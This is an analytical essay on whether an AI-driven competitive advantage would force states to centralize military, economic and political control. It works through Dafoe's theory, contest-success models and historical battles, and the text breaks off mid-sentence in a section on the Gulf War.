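# How large AI's competitive advantage must be to make centralizing adoption compulsory

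## How competition can force a technology on a state

Scholars of international relations have long held that rivalry between states shapes their internal organization. A government that taxes, arms or manufactures less effectively than its neighbours risks losing wars and wealth to them, so its leaders have a reason to copy methods they would not otherwise choose. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) applied this reasoning to the sovereign territorial state, arguing that economic rationalization, together with a greater capacity to wage war, gave it an edge over other forms of political organization. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make centralized states much stronger than decentralized ones. If they are right, decentralized states may have to centralize or accept domination.

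Suppose two neighbouring states are equal in size and wealth. One has merged its AI laboratories into a single national project and put its forces under a small command staff that directs autonomous weapons. It also uses AI to steer investment and watch the population. The other has competing laboratories, officers who can refuse an order, private investors and an elected legislature, and its citizens want to keep all of these. They could refuse AI altogether, adopt it within their existing institutions, or adopt it and centralize as their rival has. Anyone who claims they must centralize has to show that the other two options would fail.

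Adoption is compulsory, as the term is used here, when a state would rather avoid a technology but adopts it because refusing would probably lead to defeat, subordination or ruinous decline. A technology's advantage is the factor by which adopting it multiplies a state's effective power against an otherwise equal rival. The margin from centralizing is the power of a state that uses AI and centralizes, divided by the power the same state would have if it used AI without centralizing. If AI doubled a state's power but the margin from centralizing were only 1.02, its citizens would have a pressing reason to adopt AI but a far weaker one to give up their legislature.

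Centralization is the transfer of decisions and control to fewer people or bodies, and it comes in four kinds. Military command centralizes when senior commanders take over decisions from their subordinates. AI development centralizes when work moves from many laboratories to a few, or to one state project. Economic planning centralizes when a state body takes over decisions about production and investment from firms and households. Political power centralizes when fewer people can make, block or reverse government decisions. One kind can occur without another. For example, the United States centralized the development of the atomic bomb during the Second World War but continued to hold elections.

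### Dafoe's theory

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition can compel the adoption of a technology, a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change largely regardless of what people want, often said that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe repeated his reply in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

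The theory has three conditions. Societies must compete intensely, by military and economic means, for a long time. Technology must make new configurations possible, a configuration being a way of life together with the tools and organization it depends on. And some of those configurations must be superior, meaning that societies with them tend to beat societies without them. When all three conditions hold, the winning configurations spread, whether or not anybody finds them attractive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI by small steps, summarizes Dafoe's position as the view that competition constrains large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free, locally and temporarily, to make uncompetitive choices. For example, an isolated society can keep inferior weapons. Where two configurations perform equally well, societies can choose between them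 by taste or ideology.

These conditions do not by themselves make the centralized configuration win. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, a 2022 chapter for an Oxford handbook, names the military general staff and the use of markets to allocate resources as innovations in collective intelligence that have been critical to survival. Markets, however, disperse decisions. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* concludes that competition produces larger and more centralized states in dense systems but larger and more decentralized empires in sparse ones. On that analysis, competition speeds centralization only where states already have incentives to prefer direct rule. The argument about AI therefore needs a separate premise, that AI makes centralized states more effective than decentralized ones.

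Winning configurations spread through elimination, when non-adopters lose their territory, resources or independence to adopters, and through anticipatory adoption, when leaders foresee defeat and change course to avoid it. Dafoe calls the second route vicarious selection, a term he borrowed from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that bad designs fail there rather than in flight. A general staff does much the same when it studies a neighbour's war and then reorganizes its own army.

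Leaders appear to respond to competition before it defeats them. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopt faster when international power is less concentrated, which the paper interprets as stronger competition. It also finds that government policies to promote adoption are associated with concern about rising competition. This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but much weaker evidence that it compels adoption, because most governments would have wanted railways and telegraphs even without rivals.

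Anticipatory adoption is also hard to verify, since the feared defeat never arrives. Dafoe concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that one could equally well credit an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. Leaders can misjudge the threat, too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build AI far beyond human ability, notes that the case for racing assumes states are somewhat rational and understand what the technology would do for its owner. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), likewise makes his forecast depend on the technology working: if large-scale swarming by AI-directed drones and robots proved successful, other militaries "could be forced to follow suit to survive." A state that centralizes out of a mistaken fear has acted under pressure, but it would have lost little by refusing, so its adoption was not compulsory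 in the sense defined above.

### Britain and Japan

Dafoe's British example comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain at first had many small electricity systems under local control, which Hughes thought better suited to British ideas of democracy. They cost more than a large interconnected system would have, and Britain accepted the extra cost until the First World War made it excessive. (Dafoe's 2015 article names that war; in the interview he says the Second.) Britain then joined the local systems into larger ones, without first being conquered by a better-electrified power. It also gave up fairly little, since localities lost control over electricity supply but the country remained a parliamentary democracy.

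Japan is the starker case. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the country largely gave up firearms. The shogunate did this by centralizing production. It brought the gunsmiths together in one place and paid them stipends not to make guns, which protected a social order with the samurai at its head. Japan wanted little to do with foreigners, and no neighbour forced it to rearm. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags with which they could ask for a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships to complete negotiations on trade. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, which restored rule under the emperor and began a programme of modernization. Emissaries collected Western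 books on the industrial arts. By the Second World War Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

This story partly supports critics of determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on the historian Alex Roland, who argues that people can resist the historical forces around military technology, and that they exercise agency both when they invent a technology and when they choose whether to adopt it. The shoguns did choose not to adopt, for about two centuries. But as Dafoe tells it, they had that choice only as long as Western powers allowed it. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, added that the sea had made Japan hard to invade, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to refuse.

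Dafoe chose Japan because it is a clear case, and he says that most cases are not. Elsewhere, fear of defeat is hard to separate from imitation and the pursuit of status, since the societies people admire are often the rich and powerful ones. The example therefore shows that competition can force a technology on a state, but not how often this happens. It is also weak evidence about small advantages, because the gap in military technology was enormous by 1853.

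Dafoe's 2015 article makes a much stronger claim, that even a slight military advantage can have very large effects. War can magnify a small advantage because the winner may take the loser's land, people and industry, and enter the next contest larger than before. If small advantages regularly have such effects, an advantage of a few per cent from centralizing could be enough to doom the legislature in the opening example. If they do not, citizens there can accept the lost efficiency to keep institutions they value, as the British did for years with their local power stations. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how reliably the stronger side wins and how often rivals fight.

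Dafoe himself limits how far the theory applies now. He wrote in 2015 that military competition is much less severe than it used to be, and that economic competition is more open to social control. A state that falls behind in trade has time to respond with taxes, regulation or an agreement with its competitors, and it does not usually lose its independence. Wiblin gave the example of Britain today, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not design its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot. He still thought that warnings of losing ground to an adversary could move domestic politics in almost any country, which is surely right, though such warnings can work even when they are false.

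### Value erosion

AI could restore some of the lost pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states with no central authority above them guard their relative power for security, not necessarily to dominate others, and that AI may become a source of both economic competitiveness and military dominance. Dafoe compares AI with nuclear weapons, where the value of further innovation more or less levelled off once a state had a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. He thinks each further improvement in AI may remain valuable, which would keep rivals racing.

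Dafoe calls the likely result value erosion. The idea generalizes a familiar worry about safety, that developers in a race will skip precautions they would otherwise take. Whenever something of value trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest, the contestants come under pressure to give it up. Dafoe's examples of values that global economic competition may be eroding include privacy, equality and "decentralized technological development", so his concern covers the centralization of AI development. He also points to the US Department of Defense, which long favoured keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person controls what a weapon does. Citing the defence scholar Richard Danzig, he notes that even proponents of that policy concede it cannot survive where a response must be instant. In an example from business, Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for Congress included a warning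 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Dafoe offers a simple model of how much a government would sacrifice to win a race. It is a war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk or harm of a conflict until one concedes. Under standard assumptions, each player can expect to give up a third of the prize's expected value. A leader who thinks that winning improves on the status quo by as much as the status quo improves on nuclear war should therefore be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Rational players in the model have a reason to stop at some point, but Dafoe doubts that real leaders would be so restrained, since they may be overconfident or inexperienced in such contests. The sacrifice also depends on how valuable leaders believe the prize to be, so an exaggerated belief about AI would be enough to produce it.

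Dafoe argues that two centuries of fierce competition coincided with rising welfare and liberty because industrial machinery made human labour more productive and national power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry. On this view, competition favoured liberal states because their people were useful, and AI could change that by replacing workers and reducing governments' need for popular support. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe extended the argument to the internal structure of states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). They contend that a seemingly beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it makes inegalitarian states more competitive. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes their line that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

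### Compelled and chosen centralization

Rulers may also centralize because they want to and no longer have to bargain with anyone. Garfinkel made this argument in 2021, building on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of why elites accepted democracy after industrialization. Landowners had feared that voters would divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide than a field and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from schools that trained their workers, and had more to lose by refusing reform, because city crowds could riot and conscripts could resist service. Full automation would reverse most of these conditions. A ruling group whose machines do the work and put down protests would have little reason to make concessions, and a population living on welfare payments might demand more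 redistribution. Garfinkel is tentative about the theory because it is hard to confirm.

That argument does not involve a foreign rival. The two processes can be distinguished by what would happen if the rival disappeared, since compelled centralization would lose its reason while chosen centralization would continue. A verified agreement between rivals to forgo certain military uses of AI could therefore relieve compulsion, but it would do nothing about a government that wants automated police for its own purposes.

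In practice, it will be hard to tell whether a state adopts a technology because of foreign competition or because its ruler wants more power at home, since such a ruler has every reason to cite the enemy abroad. Dafoe observes that autonomous weapons, for example, will let commanders carry out orders without going through officers who might object to shooting civilians. A general may want this in order to act faster against a foreign army, while a president may want it to protect himself from his own army.

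## How large the advantage must be

A ruler who wants more power at home will centralize whatever the neighbours do. Consider instead a government that values its competing laboratories, independent officers and elected legislature, and would give them up only as protection against a rival that has already centralized. Its choice resembles buying insurance: the cost is certain, while the loss it guards against is larger but may never come. In a simple model, the government should match its rival when

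(reduction in its chance of losing) × h × L > C

Here h is the chance of a serious contest with the rival over the government's planning period, L is the loss from defeat, and C is the loss from centralizing, including any liberties citizens would give up. L and C must be in the same units, so somebody must judge how bad centralizing is compared with defeat. The reduction in the chance of losing depends on k, the factor by which centralizing multiplies a state's power. For a state that already uses AI, k includes only the gain from centralizing, because the state keeps AI's other benefits either way.

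### From relative power to the chance of winning

Economists turn relative power into a chance of victory with a contest success function. The usual one comes from Gordon Tullock, who devised it to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning favours such as a monopoly licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same reasoning covers wars, strikes and lawsuits. In Tullock's formula, the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their resources raised to a power, m:

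p₁/p₂ = (R₁/R₂)ᵐ

The exponent m measures decisiveness. A side with twice its opponent's resources has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, a 67% chance of winning. If m is 3, its odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe contests with a low exponent as "noisy". At zero the outcome is pure chance, and as the exponent grows without limit the stronger side always wins. They also explain how Tullock's formula could arise. If each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by random luck, and luck follows an inverse exponential distribution, the formula follows exactly. A larger m then means that luck varies less.

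Now take two rivals that are equal except that one has centralized. The other wins with probability 1/(1 + kᵐ). If it matches its rival, it returns to even odds. Matching therefore improves its chance by

1/2 − 1/(1 + kᵐ)

As an invented example, let L be 100 and C be 2, so that the government considers defeat fifty times as bad as centralizing, and let h be 10%. Matching must then raise its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, because 0.20 × 0.10 × 100 = 2, which equals C. A refusing state would therefore have to win less than 30% of the time, so kᵐ must exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If m is 1, centralizing must multiply the state's power by more than 2.33. If m is 3, a factor of 1.33 is enough. In general, kᵐ must exceed (hL + 2C)/(hL − 2C).

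| Chance of a serious contest (h) | k needed if m = 0.5 | k needed if m = 1 | k needed if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |
| 5% | 81 | 9.0 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.05 |

If the chance of a contest, h, is 3%, the state does better to keep its institutions and accept the risk, however strong the rival is. Matching the rival only restores even odds, so it raises the state's chance of winning by at most one half. The expected benefit is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.03 × 100 = 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2. With these values of L and C, h must be above 4% before any advantage could justify matching.

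This matters because arguments about AI and centralization tend to focus on k. Even if centralized states will be ten times as powerful, others must follow only if serious contests are likely enough, and between nuclear-armed states they may be quite unlikely. How much people value their institutions also matters. If C were 10, h would have to exceed 20%. A state that considered centralizing more than half as bad as defeat would refuse even if war were certain, but few states are likely to think this, because defeat usually destroys a country's institutions and much else.

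The inequality is also a fairly weak test of compulsion. With h at 10%, m at 1 and k at 2.33, a refusing state has a 7% chance of defeat over the period and a matching state has 5%. Matching is then just about worthwhile but hardly compulsory, since refusing would probably not lead to defeat. Compulsion in that sense requires either a much higher h or many periods of risk. If each period is a decade and the risk stays the same, the refusing state has about a 52% chance of defeat within a century, against 40% for the matching state.

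Both rivals face the same calculation. If neither state has centralized, one that does so alone raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to kᵐ/(1 + kᵐ). The other would improve its own chance by the same amount if it then centralized too. Above the threshold, each state therefore gains by centralizing, whatever the other does. Once both have centralized, their odds are even again and each is worse off by C. This is a prisoner's dilemma and an example of what Dafoe calls value erosion. An agreement not to centralize, if both could verify it, would spare them the whole loss.

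### How decisive contests are

The required advantage depends heavily on m, and nobody knows m very well. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small literature that estimates contest functions from real conflicts. One of its main data sources is a set of battles fought between 1600 and 1989, most of which lasted no more than a day. Theorists often assume that m is at most 1, but this is not evidence about wars, because they assume it partly to guarantee that their models have a convenient kind of equilibrium.

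Even a good estimate of m from battles could mislead about wars, because small advantages can add up over many battles. Suppose a state with a 22% advantage fights 101 independent battles, each with an m of 1, and the side that wins more battles wins the war. The state wins 55% of the battles but about 84% of such wars, which corresponds to an m of roughly 8 for the war as a whole. Real battles are not independent, though, because the losing side retreats to better ground, calls up reserves and changes its tactics, which all help it recover.

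Hirshleifer objected to Tullock's formula for a different reason. It implies that a side that commits no resources loses everything to an opponent that commits any. He proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. He thought the ratio suited a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference suited wars in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted.

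Which states have to match a rival depends on the formula. Under the ratio formula with m at 1, a state facing an opponent twice as strong wins a third of the time, whatever their sizes. Under Hirshleifer's formula, with a sensitivity of 0.02, a state with 100 units of power against 200 wins 12% of the time, while a state with 10 units against 20 wins 45% of the time. A doubling of the rival's power would thus push the larger state over the threshold in the example above but leave the smaller one well short of it. There may be no single critical value of k for all countries.

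Hirshleifer's version also allows for surrender. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, and the other does best to commit nothing. It still keeps about 7% of the prize, because a victor finds it costly to locate and extract everything. A government that cares much less than its rival about a disputed island may therefore prefer to concede it rather than centralize. Surrender is much less attractive if the government's independence is at stake.

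### Quality against numbers

An older model of combat gives the strongest support to the idea that small advantages decide wars. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles in which every fighter can fire at any enemy. Each side's losses then depend on how many opponents are shooting and how effective each of them is. From this follows his square law:

fighting strength = effectiveness × number²

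Under the square law, a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its enemy. If 1,000 such soldiers fight 2,000 enemies, the smaller force inflicts twice as many casualties as it suffers, because it has half as many shooters but each is four times as effective. It also has half as many people to lose, so both forces shrink at the same proportional rate and neither prevails. The square law calculation is that 4 × 1,000² equals 1 × 2,000².

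Numbers count twice in this model because each additional soldier adds fire and gives the enemy another target. If combat consisted of one-on-one duels, doubled numbers would cancel only a twofold advantage. The square law therefore best suits battles in which one side can concentrate its fire.

In Lanchester's model, a small difference in quality decides a battle between forces of equal size. If two forces of 1,000 meet and one is 10% more effective, that force destroys the other and has about 300 soldiers left. The equations include no element of chance, and Hirshleifer noted that they are the extreme case of the ratio formula in which m is infinite. Any k above 1 would then be enough to justify matching in the example, provided that h was above 4%. But the weaker side needs only about 5% more soldiers to offset a 10% advantage in effectiveness, so a rich or populous state could make up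 that sort of disadvantage without changing its constitution.

### Allies, stalemates and defenders

A state can also gain numbers from allies. If the decentralized state has an equally strong ally that is certain to fight beside it, the advantage that would justify centralizing is higher. With h at 10%, it rises from 2.33 to about 3.5 when m is 1, and from 1.33 to 1.76 when m is 3. An ally is worth less if it might not fight or if it expects its partner to do all the fighting.

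Stalemates have a similar effect. In one formula that Jia and Skaperdas review, a draw works like a victory for a third party, "Nature", whose strength never changes. If Nature is as strong as each of the two rivals before either centralizes, one contest in three ends in a draw. If a draw harms neither side, the required advantage at an m of 1 is again about 3.5. Real stalemates can be ruinous, so this figure is probably too high.

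A defender's advantage barely changes the required k. If fighting on the defensive doubles a state's odds, a refuser facing a k of 2.33 wins 46% of the time instead of 30%. But the same terrain and fortifications would also help the state if it centralized, so the gain from matching hardly changes, and the required k falls only from 2.33 to 2.29. Strong defences do more to protect decentralized institutions by discouraging attacks, which lowers h.

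### When the advantage changes the risk of conflict

So far h has been independent of k, which is doubtful because a large advantage in attack makes war more tempting for the state that has it. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that when offence has the advantage, states have a greater incentive to strike first, because they would rather attack than defend if war is coming. Even a state that does not want its neighbour's territory may attack out of fear. Measures a state takes for its own safety also look more threatening.

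A modest advantage may be enough to compel centralization if weaker states are more likely to be attacked. Suppose a centralized rival has a 10% chance of attacking a neighbour that refuses to centralize but only a 3% chance of attacking one that has matched it. With k at 1.5 and m at 1, the expected loss from refusing is 0.10 × 0.60 × 100, or 6. The expected loss from matching is 0.03 × 0.50 × 100, or 1.5, plus the cost of 2, for a total of 3.5. The state should therefore match. If the chance of attack, h, were the same whether or not the state matched, an advantage of 1.5 would be too small to justify matching at either 3% or 10%.

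A very large advantage may instead produce coercion without war. *Technological Change and the International System*, by the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Ulvund Solstad, models a dispute in which two states each choose whether to escalate or back down. The weaker state fights only if its chance of winning is greater than the cost of fighting, expressed as a share of what it would lose by giving way. If that cost is one quarter and m is 1, the weaker state gives way whenever its opponent is more than three times as strong. Counting only wars would make this relationship look peaceful even though the stronger state always gets what it wants, so h should also include demands that a state cannot safely refuse.

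In the same model, evenly matched states also suffer losses, because both escalate and end up fighting. A state facing a rival four times as strong gives way in every dispute and loses the whole stake. If it matches the rival, it loses the stake half the time and always loses a further quarter of the stake's value in fighting, for an expected loss of three quarters. Matching therefore gains it 25% of the stake, somewhat less than the 30% from the simpler calculation. Coercion makes refusal look worse, but it does not necessarily lower the advantage needed to justify centralizing.

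How bad defeat would be, L in the inequality, depends on the rival, and is small between friends. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can deploy early, with more risk, or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that does not regard its opponent's victory as catastrophic is less inclined to cut corners on safety. The authors think Britain, for example, would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might well do so.

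The size of the gap matters in their model as well. A hostile state slightly behind the leader may gamble, while one too far behind gives up. The simple inequality leaves this out, since it rests on the assumption that any state willing to accept C can catch up. If AI gave its leading user an enormous advantage that others could not reproduce, a weaker state that centralized would bear C without restoring even odds.

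### What leaders believe

Governments act on their estimates of k and h. Suppose m is 1, h is 10%, and a leader thinks centralizing will triple the state's power when it will add only 20%. The apparent benefit of matching is 2.5, which exceeds the cost of 2, so the leader centralizes. The true benefit is about 0.45. The mistake may then spread, because the rival sees the reorganization and infers that its neighbour has good evidence for it.

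The American atomic bomb project shows that believing a rival may gain a powerful weapon can lead a country to accept grave risks. According to Stafford and colleagues, the United States decided to build the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one. That fear helped keep the project going even though some physicists worried, right up to the first test in 1945, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Americans were right about the weapon's power but badly wrong about Germany, which was nowhere near having a bomb, though their fear was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

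Leaders sometimes reply that they must prepare for the worst even if it is unlikely. The limit of one half applies to this argument too. At an h of 10%, a leader who sees a one-in-five chance that k is 10, and otherwise expects no advantage, should value matching at only about 0.8. Even if the advantage would be overwhelming, the leader would have to think it at least 40% likely to justify a cost of 2. A small chance of a very large k is therefore a poor reason to centralize, unless the leader also thinks a contest is quite likely.

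Leaders may also count only part of C. *Technological Change and the International System* quotes Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union lagged the leading economies by half a century or more and would "go under" unless it caught up within a decade. Peasants and prisoners bore much of the burden of his response. If a ruler in the running example feels only a tenth of C, so that it is 0.2 instead of 2, an advantage of 1.31 is enough to justify centralizing when m is 1 and h is 3%. No advantage would justify it to citizens who counted all of C. States where few people make decisions may therefore centralize further under pressures that would not lead a democracy to do so.

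### Slight advantages over long periods

Dafoe's claim that even a slight military advantage can have very large effects holds up poorly for a single contest. If k is 1.05 and m is 1, matching is not worth a cost of 2 even when war is certain. If m is 3, matching is worth that cost only when the chance of war is at least 55%. A 5% advantage is compelling at moderate levels of risk only in something close to Lanchester's world, where the stronger side always wins.

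The claim may still hold for a long series of contests. Biologists describe the spread of a favoured gene with an equation that one can also apply to states. If p is the share of states that have adopted a form of organization, then

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

where s is the yearly rate at which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows. Spread is slow at first because there are few adopters, and slow at the end because there are few states left to convert. The natural logarithm of the ratio rises by s each year. To go from 1 adopter in 100 to 99 in 100, it has to rise by about 9.2, so the change takes 9.2/s years. At an s of 1% a year that is some 920 years, and at 10% it is 92.

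The size of s depends on how often states fight as well as on k. Suppose each state has a 1% chance each year of fighting a randomly chosen opponent, and the loser adopts the winner's form of organization. Then s is 0.01 × (kᵐ − 1)/(kᵐ + 1). With a 5% advantage and an m of 1, the centralized form would take nearly 38,000 years to spread from 1% to 99% of states. With an m of 3, it would take about 12,600 years. Even if centralized states won every war, it would take 920 years, because wars would be too rare to spread it faster.

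So slight advantages can have very large effects, but defeat in war spreads them extremely slowly. Dafoe allows for this in his 80,000 Hours interview when he says that "eventually the pressure from that group will come to all the rest." People deciding whether to keep a legislature need to know how long that will take. An s of 1% raises the share of adopters from 50% to 55% over twenty years, and by then the relevant technology may be quite different. An s of 10% raises it to 88% over the same period, which those people could not sensibly ignore.

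Conquest could speed up the process, because a state that absorbs its neighbour is larger in the next war. With k at 1.05 and m at 3, an adopter has a 54% chance of beating an equal-sized non-adopter. If it wins and absorbs the loser, it has a 90% chance against the next one. This is probably the best argument for Dafoe's view. But with a 5% advantage, the first war is decided mostly by luck, and conquest magnifies the result whichever side wins. The non-adopter wins 46% of the time, and after absorbing the loser it has an 87% chance against another adopter.

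### Does international pressure speed up adoption?

Elimination is slow, so a form of organization can spread within a few decades only if wars are very frequent or governments copy it before they lose. Milner and Solstad's study, which bears on the second possibility, followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Its main analysis had more than 80,000 observations. They measured yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway, for each technology in each country. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear technologically backward.

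They measured competition by how evenly power was spread among states, using each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. They argue that when a few states hold most of the power, other countries face fewer rivals they could hope to resist or overtake. Their data fit this at least roughly, since years with less concentrated power had more wars, more militarized disputes and higher military spending.

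A fall of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Units per person double in about sixteen years at the first rate and about twelve at the second. The difference was larger than those associated with war, civil war or a comparable change in political regime. It grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use. That result makes it more likely that security was part of the reason for the faster adoption.

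To see which came first, they used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what its own past predicts. Changes in concentration predicted later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Adoption is therefore less likely to have driven the balance of power over short periods. A third factor could still explain both, and the tests cover only one world history, with a handful of large swings in concentration. They found the same relationship after allowing for the Cold War and the years following the world wars.

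Even so, a four-year difference in doubling time is far from enough to make adoption compulsory. The study covers only physical technology, not management practices or education, and it does not test whether competition makes governments centralize. One result points away from centralization, since countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic.

Sweden's railways are one example of such pressure. By 1853 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Attempts to build them with private capital had failed, large landowners feared the political effects of industrialization, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. Swedish politicians saw the European order breaking down and soon agreed to large public investments, though they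 did not at first fear a direct attack. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.

The military value of railways had been familiar for years, and nobody disputed it in the debates of 1853 and 1854. But Europe now looked more dangerous, so in the model's terms h had risen while k stayed much the same. Sweden did centralize in one respect, by giving government officials what one history calls "authoritarian powers" over the planning and construction of the main lines. The chief of these officials was Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's mechanical corps. Sweden still had its parliament in the early 1870s, when railway-building took almost 15% of government revenue.

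## When better weapons decided wars and when they did not

Swedish politicians paid for railways because war seemed more likely than before. Most people who expect AI to force states to centralize argue instead that the competitive advantage it gives, k, will be too large to refuse. They can cite some striking precedents from military history.

The most lopsided of these battles took place on 2 September 1898 outside Omdurman, in Sudan. General Herbert Kitchener commanded about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. They faced some 52,000 followers of the Khalifa Abdullahi, who ruled the Islamic state that the Mahdist movement had founded in the 1880s. Kitchener had modern rifles, 44 Maxim machine guns and 80 artillery pieces, counting those on his Nile gunboats. Roughly a third of the Khalifa's men had rifles, many of them old, and the rest carried spears and swords. The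 Khalifa's army charged in daylight across an open plain. Kitchener's artillery opened fire when they were about a mile and a half away, and few got within 300 yards. About 10,800 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side, and the Khalifa lost his capital the same day.

Kitchener's army killed 225 men for each one it lost, although it had half as many soldiers. Under Lanchester's square law, this means each of his soldiers was about 450 times as effective as an opponent. Weapons explain only part of that figure, because the Khalifa's tactics could hardly have suited his enemy better. Some of his commanders had wanted to attack at night, when rifles and artillery would have been much less useful. The British also lost heavily the one time they gave up their advantage. The 21st Lancers, a cavalry regiment of about 400 men, charged with lances into a large force hiding in a dry watercourse.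 Within minutes 21 of them died, more than two-fifths of all the deaths on Kitchener's side.

Fifteen years earlier the same movement had destroyed an army that had modern weapons. In 1883 William Hicks, a retired British officer, led about 10,000 Egyptian troops into the Sudanese interior with breech-loading rifles, artillery and early machine guns. His men were thirsty and poorly trained, and the Mahdists surrounded them in thick bush. Only a few hundred survived. Kitchener's troops were better trained, and he had built a railway across the desert to supply them.

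### The Gulf War

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks. Of 795,000 coalition troops, 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts this loss rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France in 1939–40.

Hardly anyone had expected this. The best published forecast of American losses was too high by a factor of three, most by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections reportedly by a factor of more than 200. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) cites a Reuters headline that put potential casualties at 100,000. According to Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, planners at the US Third Army greatly overestimated the casualties and the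 length of the war. The Dupuy Institute, which works from data on past battles, came much closer.

Many people concluded that precision weapons and better sensors had transformed war, and one battle in particular seemed to support them. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment met a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, with 9 M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Over the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

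Biddle thinks technology alone cannot explain such results. The US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without the M1's thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1 tanks usually lost mock battles to a well-drilled opponent simulating T-72s. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, so bombing had not destroyed the force beforehand. The Republican Guard did not simply give up either, since it returned fire at 73 Easting and counterattacked after dark.

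### Biddle's theory of force employment

Biddle later developed a general theory in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy almost any mass of soldiers crossing open ground, as the Khalifa's did, so armies survive by giving the enemy few targets. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, lists the techniques in what Biddle calls the modern system, including cover, concealment, dispersion and combined arms.

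In an attack, small groups move from one piece of cover to the next while artillery and machine guns keep the defenders' heads down. Tanks destroy the machine guns that would stop the infantry, and infantry find the hidden anti-tank teams. Defenders dig in, hide, prepare several lines of defence and hold back reserves to meet a breakthrough. A gun that can hit a tank 3,000 metres away gains little from its range if the tank stays hidden until the gun is 300 metres away. New weapons therefore do the most damage to armies that are bad at hiding and coordinating.

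Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, had reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* reports his finding that average daily casualty rates in battle had mostly fallen since 1600, although weapons had become far more lethal. He attributed this mainly to changes in how people fought.

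The Iraqis at 73 Easting made the mistakes that are most damaging according to Biddle's theory. They parked vehicles on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which could not stop a tank round and were the only visible features on a flat desert. Their forward observation posts sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi tank crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many of the first tanks the Americans hit were probably empty.

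Analysts used an unusually detailed record of the battle to refight it by computer, changing one or two things at a time. Biddle reported these results for an American force of 68 armoured vehicles:

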